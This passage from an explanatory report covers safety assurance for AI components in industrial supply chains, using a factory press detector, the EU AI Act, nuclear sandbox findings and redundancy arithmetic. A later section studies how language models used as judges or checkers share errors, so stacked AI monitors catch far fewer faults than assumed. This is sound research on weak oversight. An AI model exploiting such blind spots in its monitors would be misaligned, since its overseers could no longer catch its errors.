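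Neumann and Singh developed their conceptual argument for language models and took no measurements, so it does not show how often such combinations occur in factories. The time budget shows that the mechanism is ordinary, though. The mechanism also limits what a supplier can promise. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and technology. Even if a model developer can state how quickly its detector recognises a person, it cannot state that the press is safe.

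### What gets lost between companies

Companies tend to pass on assumptions without the reasons for them. The model developer may know that the camera has to hang at four metres because nearly all the training images were taken from that height. The integrator copies only "4 m" onto a drawing, and the contractor treats it like any other dimension. The carmakers' labelling instructions changed in much the same way as they passed through suppliers. A line explaining why the height matters would be easy to add to the drawing.

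Sometimes a supplier withholds information on purpose. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the full report on the British nuclear trial, warns that intellectual property issues may arise when customers ask suppliers for evidence about AI components or training data. The plant owner often needs less than the supplier fears. It has little use for the weights, but it needs the labelling rule, the conditions the images cover, the miss rate for each posture and a list of known failures. If even these are secret, an outside assessor could examine them in confidence and report only the conclusions.

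Publishing everything would not fully solve the problem either. Neumann and Singh point out that a model with openly available weights can be part of software that outsiders cannot inspect, and that some disclosures would help attackers.

If the detector runs on the model developer's servers, the developer can replace it overnight for every customer without any handover. Some businesses that relied on Claude in August 2025 got worse answers although they had changed nothing. A plant that runs its stored test images through the detector every morning would notice the change, but it also needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version.

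After an injury, each of these organisations may have a defence: the labelling firm followed its instructions, the developer published the detector's limits, the integrator's acceptance test passed, and the contractor fitted an approved part. If all of this is true, an investigator will struggle to say who should pay and who should make the repair. The repair is more urgent, because other plants may have the same detector.

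### Mapping a chain with the people around it

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied how much of such a chain outsiders can reconstruct. They worked with a Dutch city that publishes a register of its algorithms, with 18 in use. They chose Avola, software that applies written welfare law and advises caseworkers on whether somebody is eligible for benefits. An independent contractor developed it.

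The study involved eight people: four municipal staff, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman (who mediates between citizens and the city), and two from civil society organisations. The researchers drew a first map from the register and other documents. Six participants then marked up printed copies in three-hour workshops, working alone for 40 minutes and with others for 40. The researchers merged the six maps and used the result for an STPA.

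Each group added different missing parts to the map. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the software. Civil society staff added ways to complain outside the city administration, such as the data protection authority and the courts, and asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the version in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them called the contact between citizen and caseworker "the only human connection" on the map.

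The analysis suggested hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone. In one scenario, a citizen wrongly refused benefits complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker who handled the case. The city's impact assessment showed that nobody tracked error rates and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If staff settle each complaint separately, nobody notices that twenty share a cause, and nobody asks the contractor for a correction.

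The study did not show that any of these possible failures had happened. It was small, and the researchers did not interview Avola's developers because their main subject was the register. Avola follows rules that people wrote, so a contractor who did hear about an error could find the faulty rule. The developer of a learned component would have more difficulty finding the cause of a reported error.

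A factory could copy the method in an afternoon, and would probably find an organisation missing from the list of seven above. The night cleaner may work for a cleaning company, which decides when cleaners arrive, what they wear and whether they kneel to scrub the floor. Those decisions affect how often the detector faces its hardest cases, and the company may not know that the detector exists.

### Agreements between customer and supplier

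Carmakers have divided safety work among suppliers for decades. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, requires a development interface agreement when a customer and a supplier share the work. The agreement names a safety manager on each side, assigns each activity, and lists the information and documents the two will exchange. It also covers technical targets the supplier must meet. A brake supplier therefore knows before it starts which hazard analysis it must deliver and whom to tell if it finds a problem.

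A similar agreement for the press might include these terms:

- The camera and detector together take no more than 1.20 seconds to recognise a person, and the arm takes no more than 0.60 seconds to stop.
- The model developer gives 30 days' notice of any update, and the plant can refuse it.
- The developer supplies its labelling rule and its test results for each posture.
- The plant reports every probable miss within a week, and the developer warns all its customers about any fault it confirms.
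- One named person at the plant owner is responsible for the total stopping time after handover.

The two time limits add up to 1.80 seconds, just inside the 1.88 available. They would have caught the combination of changes described earlier. The developer's update brings recognition to 1.10 seconds, which is within its limit, but the slower camera then takes it to 1.25, which is not. The heavier gripper takes the arm to 0.70, which also exceeds its limit. Exceeding either limit would require somebody to check the total.

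Such agreements usually bind only two parties. The maintenance contractor has no contract with the model developer, so somebody has to write all the agreements from the same budget to make their limits match. The integrator is the natural choice before handover, and the plant owner can take over the budget afterwards.

Incident reports are valuable because a single plant has too few incidents to reveal a pattern. If the detector misses 1 person in 10,000, each plant has about one miss a year, which its staff can easily dismiss as a fluke. Across 50 plants there are about 50 misses a year. If 30 of them involve people in the same kind of reflective jacket, the pattern is obvious to anyone who has all the reports. The model developer is well placed to collect them. An insurer with many similar customers could also do it, if it asked about near misses as well as claims.

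### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these arrangements into law. It defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The table summarises the main duties for systems the Act classes as high-risk.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
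| Provider | Manage risks, govern the data, design for human oversight, write instructions, monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents |
| Supplier of a component | Agree in writing with the provider what information, technical access and help it will give |
| Importer or distributor | Check that the required assessment, marking and documents exist |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend use and tell the provider if it appears dangerous |

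The provider is mainly responsible for data governance. It has to examine where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what they assumed it represents. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose. A deployer has a narrower duty to make sure that any input data it controls suits that purpose. For a camera system, the provider would be responsible if the data lacked pictures of kneeling people, while the plant owner, as the deployer, would have to keep the lens clean.

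The provider and the deployer share responsibility for human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. The deployer has to give people the training, authority and support to do so. Both can meet these duties and still leave a gap. For example, the provider may fit a well-designed stop button and the plant may station a well-trained operator beside it, without either checking whether the operator has enough time to press it.

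A deployer can also become a provider by selling the system under its own brand, modifying it substantially, or repurposing it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Suppose the plant buys software that counts people and carts to plan traffic on the factory floor, and a manager then uses it to rate how hard individual employees work. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use under the Act, so the plant takes on the provider's duties, including those for training data it has never seen. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

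The duty to agree terms in writing does not apply to most free and open-source components, though it still applies to general-purpose AI models. A developer that builds on a free image classifier may therefore find that no upstream supplier is required to explain the classifier.

### Which dates apply, and to which machines

Most high-risk duties are not yet in force. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as evaluating workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. It also added fines for initial providers that fail to cooperate with a new provider, and for breaches of the duty to make written agreements.

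Late standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has mainly bought itself time. That seems fair for the dates, but the law also made other changes for machinery.

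It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as data governance, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The rules they must reflect do not include Article 25, which covers deployers who become providers and written agreements with suppliers, or Article 26, which covers deployers.

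For a press in the EU, the duties that cross company borders therefore have the least certain future. The Commission could still include similar duties, since it must keep protection consistent with the Act. Workplace safety law also still applies to the plant owner, and under the Machinery Regulation a company that substantially modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's duties. But a plant owner who wants the labelling rule from its supplier would be wise to require it in the contract now.

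The seller's description of the detector can also affect whether it counts as a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The European Union specifies that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that functions solely for convenience or performance are not safety functions. A seller might market the detector as a way to avoid wear on the arm, while the plant relies on it to protect people. The second half of the definition may still cover the detector, but the two companies could have a long dispute over whether it does.

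The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing old products but gives providers a reason to delay major improvements.

### Independent audits and unfinished standards

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

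The EU Act requires individual systems to be assessed before sale, sometimes by the provider and sometimes by an outside body. The Illinois audits examine the developer every year, so an auditor can notice if its practices have worsened since the last audit. But they cover only a few very large companies at the top of the supply chain, which are unlikely to include the firm that trains a factory detector. Neither scheme would normally send an auditor to inspect a press two years after handover, even if it now had a new gripper and a replacement camera.

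An auditor also needs criteria to audit against. Two documents are meant to provide them for AI with safety functions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and complements ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to meet urgent needs before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is more relevant to a factory because it covers AI and functional safety across industries. It was still in draft in 2025, so a buyer should check for a published edition before writing it into a contract.

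Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), another study for the British nuclear regulator, concludes that AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing deployed systems. Adelard expects techniques for assuring algorithm supply chains only in the second of three research phases, and places the nuclear industry early in the first. For now, two competent auditors could reasonably ask the same supplier for different evidence.

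### What the nuclear sandbox found

ONR ran its sandbox, the joint trial of AI for computer vision, with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive, the defence nuclear regulator and four companies from the industry. ONR says more than 20 people from ten organisations took part.

The participants worked through each proposal in two-hour technical sessions, half-day workshops and a full-day meeting. They also drafted parts of mock safety cases built on the claims that the requirements were sufficiently defined, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them.

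One proposal was for AI to inspect X-ray images of welds first. A radiographer would then examine every image the AI flagged for a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. The target was the industry's current standard, a 90% probability of detecting such defects with 95% confidence. Detecting all of 29 independent defects in a test would be enough, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The developers trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so those tests cannot measure how often the AI would reject a sound weld.

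The other proposal concerned nuclear waste. One tool would use video of falling drops to judge how runny sludge is, and another would pick out particular items for sorting. The sorting model detected about 80% of items, whereas the existing manual process puts none in the wrong category. A gamma detector would check the radioactivity of the items the AI identified but, as described, would not catch any the AI overlooked.

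ONR found no fundamental reason why these approaches would be incompatible with existing British regulation, which sets goals and lets companies choose how to meet them. Whether a particular system is safe enough will depend on its detailed design, and the findings are not a formal regulatory position. ONR also concluded that not every change requires complete revalidation and that an impact assessment should decide how much is needed. Adelard takes the stricter view that any change to the data, algorithm or training process requires complete revalidation.

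According to the report, an operator can hand over some governance work to suppliers but remains legally accountable. The operator therefore has to be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise to judge what it is buying. ONR says these skills are limited in the nuclear sector. A factory with 50 employees will probably have to hire them.

The trial did not really test this advice, because its short timetable limited suppliers' chances to join and the weld and sludge tools are in-house projects. ONR and its partners therefore discussed how to deal with a secretive supplier without one taking part. A later sandbox could include a supplier that refuses to share its training data, to find out what evidence the regulator would accept instead. ONR plans to review progress on the current proposals in early 2027.

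### Do more organisations mean more checks?

When several organisations work on one press, each has a chance to notice a fault. Suppose the labelling firm's reviewers, the developer's testers and the integrator would each independently catch 80% of a certain kind of fault. Only 0.2³, or 0.8%, would get past all three. They also look at different things, which one company's staff might not. For example, an integrator on the factory floor may see the cleaner whom the labellers missed.

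But each organisation may check less because the others are checking too. If the developer cuts its testing because the integrator will test, the integrator relies on the developer's certificate, and both assume that the labels are sound, each might catch only 40% of faults. Together they would then miss 0.6³, or 21.6%, slightly more than a single careful checker would miss. In Tempe, Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car and relied on a human operator instead.

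Neither Neumann and Singh nor de Troya and colleagues measured which effect is usually stronger. That probably depends on whether the checks differ and whether somebody is responsible for the result. Three companies that read the same test report provide little more than one check. A plant owner can find out how much it relies on others by asking each supplier what the supplier examined itself and what it took on trust.

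The plant owner can also test the complete press after any organisation makes a change. A fitter rolls a dummy towards the arm at walking speed, and a timer records whether the arm stops soon enough. The test does not require any supplier to reveal a secret, and it would have exposed the missing 0.07 seconds. A late stop would not show which change caused it, so the owner would still need the interface agreements to find out.

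## How much risk the added controls remove

A factory can roughly estimate how much safer its reviewers, monitors and barriers make the press by multiplying a few numbers. It will have to guess most of those numbers.

Suppose harmful influences enter the detector twice a year, for example when a labelling rule leaves out half-hidden people. A review misses 20% of these influences, and a test of the finished detector misses 30%. If the two checks miss independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. About 2 × 0.06, or 0.12, harmful influences then get through each year, which is roughly one every eight years. Each further independent check multiplies this rate by the share of influences it misses.

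The result is the number of influences, not injuries, and an influence that gets through stays in the detector until somebody finds it. If that takes two years on average, the detector contains 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 undiscovered influences at any time. Repeating the test often enough to find them within six months would reduce this to 0.06.

The starting rate is hard to know, because the factory can count only the influences that somebody eventually finds. The rate can also change. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. The turbine might then shut down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown would place a demand on the reactor's safety systems, which would be as reliable as before but would have to work more often.

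The multiplication also assumes that an influence the review missed is no harder to catch than any other. This is often wrong, because the review has already caught the easy ones.

### How a shared cause limits similar checks

Reliability engineers have the same problem with duplicate pumps and sensors, and the beta-factor model is a simple way to handle it. It assumes that a share β (beta) of each check's misses has a cause that defeats all the checks at once, and that the rest happen independently. For k similar checks that each miss a share m, the chance that all of them miss is approximately:

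βm + ((1 − β)m)ᵏ

The first term covers misses with a shared cause, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With m = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the first term is 0.06 and the second is 0.14ᵏ.

| Number of similar checks | All miss if independent | All miss if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.0% |

Adding reviewers cannot reduce the figure below 6%, because they all work from the same faulty instructions. The labellers who voted under a bad rule had the same problem.

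Instead of hiring a third reviewer, the factory could stage a test with people walking around the press. Suppose this test misses 30% of influences, more than any single reviewer does. If its misses are unrelated to the reviewers' misses, the share that gets past every check still falls from 8.0% to 8.0% × 0.3, or 2.4%. The test would be more useful than a third reviewer even if it missed three quarters of the influences that reached it.

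IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, gives values of roughly 1% to 10% for β, the share of failures that affect both of two duplicate sensors at once. β is probably higher for reviewers who share a rulebook, an employer and a deadline, because they have more in common than two sensors do.

A shared cause of failure can also be a physical part, such as a brake that both the detector and the light barrier rely on to stop the arm. Suppose 1,000 people a year walk all the way to the arm. The detector misses 1 in 1,000 of them, and the light barrier and the brake each fail 1 time in 10,000. The detector and the barrier both fail for 0.0001 people a year, but the brake fails for 0.1 people a year. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the brake, so a second light barrier would hardly reduce it.

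### Programs written separately

Engineers can rarely work out β from first principles, so they need evidence of how often separate efforts fail together. Some of that evidence comes from an experiment on N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

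Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task with each other and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the results with a reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. Instead, two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

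About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer looked for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already tested. Shared training was not an obvious cause either, because each common fault they had analysed involved programs from both universities. Competent people seem to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

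The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications and did not mean that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the technique still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work.

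Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to places where the specification was especially hard or ambiguous.

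Voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that voted failed 131 times, and more than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, voting would have removed nearly all of them, and the average for a group of three would have been below one.

### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The second nurse therefore removed 29% of the errors, and the researchers who ran the study doubted whether such a small improvement mattered clinically. If the second nurse had independently caught 80% of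 the errors, about 0.6 per 1,000 would have remained.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a similar figure, a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors more than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not define or investigate how well nurses followed independent double-checking, so a weak result could mean that the method does not work or that nurses did not use it.

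*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation. In a primed check, one nurse might say "Five milligrams, yes?" and the other would look at the label expecting a five. The record would show two signatures for either kind of check. The review also lists practical obstacles, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

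Surveys are even harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked only high-alert medicines during preparation had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked everything. But units with no double-check had only 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance. If double-checking explained the pattern, the units without it should have had the highest odds. The answers also depend on which errors staff noticed and were willing to report.

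The factory cannot get a value for β from this evidence, but it does suggest that having the second reviewer decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision would be an easy improvement.

### Language models that check each other

AI developers often have one language model check another, because models are faster and cheaper than people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

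Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and other similarities. A developer who buys a better model as a checker may therefore reduce m while increasing β. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

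Adding more judges does not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With an average correlation of φ between the judges' errors, k judges are equivalent to about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes.

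All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for a panel of independent judges. The correct answers in this experiment were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable interpretations. The panel also included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer judges will not necessarily be more independent if more accurate models share more errors, as Kim and colleagues found.

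Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checkers. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and their misses have a correlation ρ (rho), both miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ and p₂ at 20% and ρ at 0.25, this is 4% + 4%, or 8%, the same as the beta-factor model gave with β = 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the average correlation between the models' errors was also 0.25. A β of 0.3 is therefore realistic for two language models that check the same claim.

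Choosing models from different families helped only slightly. When the researchers used a simple classifier to read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing across families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how accurate each model is. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer should measure it for the pair being used and not rely on the two models having different makers.

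The same work describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The researchers gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This test cannot reveal a consistent mistake, such as accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one. A factory could similarly compare a detector's answers on an image and its mirror image, but the comparison would not reveal a mistake if the detector missed the kneeling cleaner in both.

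### Why a human response counts for a factor of ten at most

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries also need a figure for human reliability. Their usual method, layer of protection analysis, resembles the multiplication above. They estimate how often something will go wrong, multiply by the chance that each independent layer of protection fails, and compare the result with a target. They commonly assume that an operator who has to respond to an alarm will fail at least 1 time in 10, so the response can reduce the calculated risk at most tenfold. IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, sets the same limit for a protection layer that relies on the plant's ordinary control system, which often raises the alarm.

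The operator earns even this credit only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that failed, the operator knows exactly what to do, and there is enough time to do it, often ten minutes or more. A second operator at the same panel does not normally earn another factor of ten, because both people rely on the same alarm.

Suppose the lamps above the press fail twice a year, and an alarm tells the operator to shut the press down before the next shift. The cap credits the operator with handling at most 9 in 10 of these failures, which leaves 0.2 unhandled failures a year. Without the cap, a manager might claim with no evidence that the operator forgets only 1 time in 1,000, which would leave 0.002 and make an automatic shutdown look unnecessary. The calculation gives no credit for an operator who is supposed to save someone the detector missed, because the arm would stop too late.

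A cap is crude because it treats an alert expert and a tired trainee alike, but even experts can act confidently on a false belief. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 at Kegworth in 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine because it supplied the cabin's air in the earlier 737 models they knew, although several instruments correctly showed the fault was on the left. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

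A failure chance of 1 in 10 is probably too optimistic for a person who has to find an error without an alarm. In the classic medicine study, the second nurse missed about 7 in 10 errors.

### Can outside controls make up for a component nobody understands?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence in any system. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for a certain number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%. A critical system on an airliner should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

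Aircraft makers can still justify such systems because they understand the design. If their analysis makes them 95% confident that a system has no faults, a period of testing without failures can support a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. That may be enough to cover a small fleet's first year, and the experience from that year then helps to justify the next. A learned component's developers lack this initial confidence because nobody can examine the weights and explain why they should work.

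Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can analyse with ordinary methods. Adelard likewise bases its safety case on the surrounding system. The two sources are not independent, however, because Robin Bloomfield co-founded Adelard.

Other engineers want to make the component itself trustworthy with better training, testing and internal safeguards. A strong argument for their approach is that a guard can only prevent dangers it can detect. An ordinary navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area, but a guard for a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard without AI may brake too crudely or too often, while a guard that uses AI for perception is itself hard to justify.

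Adding a second AI system does not solve the problem. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million demands, but Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to confirm that independence. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

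The risk at the factory press depends on the light barrier. The brake fails for 0.1 of the 1,000 people who reach the arm each year. If the factory assumes that the detector misses everybody, the barrier fails for another 0.1, for a total of about 0.2. Giving the detector full credit would reduce the total only to about 0.1, because the brake failures would remain. The safety argument therefore hardly depends on the detector, which nobody can explain.

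Suppose carts also have to pass within a metre of the arm. The barrier would stop the press for every cart, so the factory would have to remove it. The detector would then be the only protection, and it would miss one person a year even if the estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right.

Outside controls can make up for a lack of understanding of the AI when something simple, such as an interrupted light beam, separates a safe situation from a dangerous one. They are much weaker when only the AI can tell the difference. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that conventional technology cannot always prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and that some consequences may be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify.

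Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the AI and the simple guard, similar to one used in nuclear plants. These plants often have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system for emergencies. In a self-driving car, the main AI might recognize a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency brake would detect only an unknown obstacle and stop the car violently. A second AI system that also treated the box as an unknown obstacle could change lanes early, avoiding the need for emergency braking. The second system does not need extreme reliability, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare.

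In a related recommendation, the National Academies say that a system should allow for uncertainty in what it perceives. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and check again when it is closer. In the factory, the arm could slow down when the detector has low confidence, and the light barrier would stop the arm if somebody came closer.

### What the controls cost

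Delay is the easiest drawback to calculate. With two harmful influences a year, a third similar reviewer reduces the number that get through each year from 0.159 to 0.125, which means catching one more about every 30 years. If the factory makes 40 changes a year and the extra review delays each by two days, it accepts about 2,400 days of delay for every additional influence it catches. The staged test misses 30% of harmful influences, but it does so independently of the reviewers. It would catch one more about every nine years, more than three times as many as the third reviewer for the same delay per change.

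False alarms add up as well. Two detectors might each raise a false alarm for 20 of the 5,000 carts that pass in a week. If either detector can stop the press and they react to different carts, the press stops needlessly 40 times a week. If both have to agree and their false alarms are independent, it stops needlessly only about once every twelve weeks. But if each detector independently misses 1% of people, requiring agreement raises the share of people missed from 0.01% to about 2%. Needless stops also add to operators' alert fatigue.

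A sensitive guard can also make the main system perform worse. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a self-driving car may have to reject the best safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the emergency brake.

Some checks stop working without the records showing it. Suppose the factory's first reviewer, who misses 20% of harmful influences, becomes too busy to read every change and signs every second one unread. The reviewer now misses 60%. If the test still misses 30%, the number of harmful influences that get through rises from 0.12 to 0.36 a year, while the records show that every review took place.

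The factory can find out by planting known faults, such as a change request with the wrong threshold, and removing them before they reach the press. Suppose two reviewers separately check 100 planted faults and each misses 20. If their misses are independent, they should have about four in common. If they have eight in common, β is probably near 0.3, since chance alone would produce eight or more only about 2% of the time. The result applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, so the factory should ask someone from outside the team to choose them.
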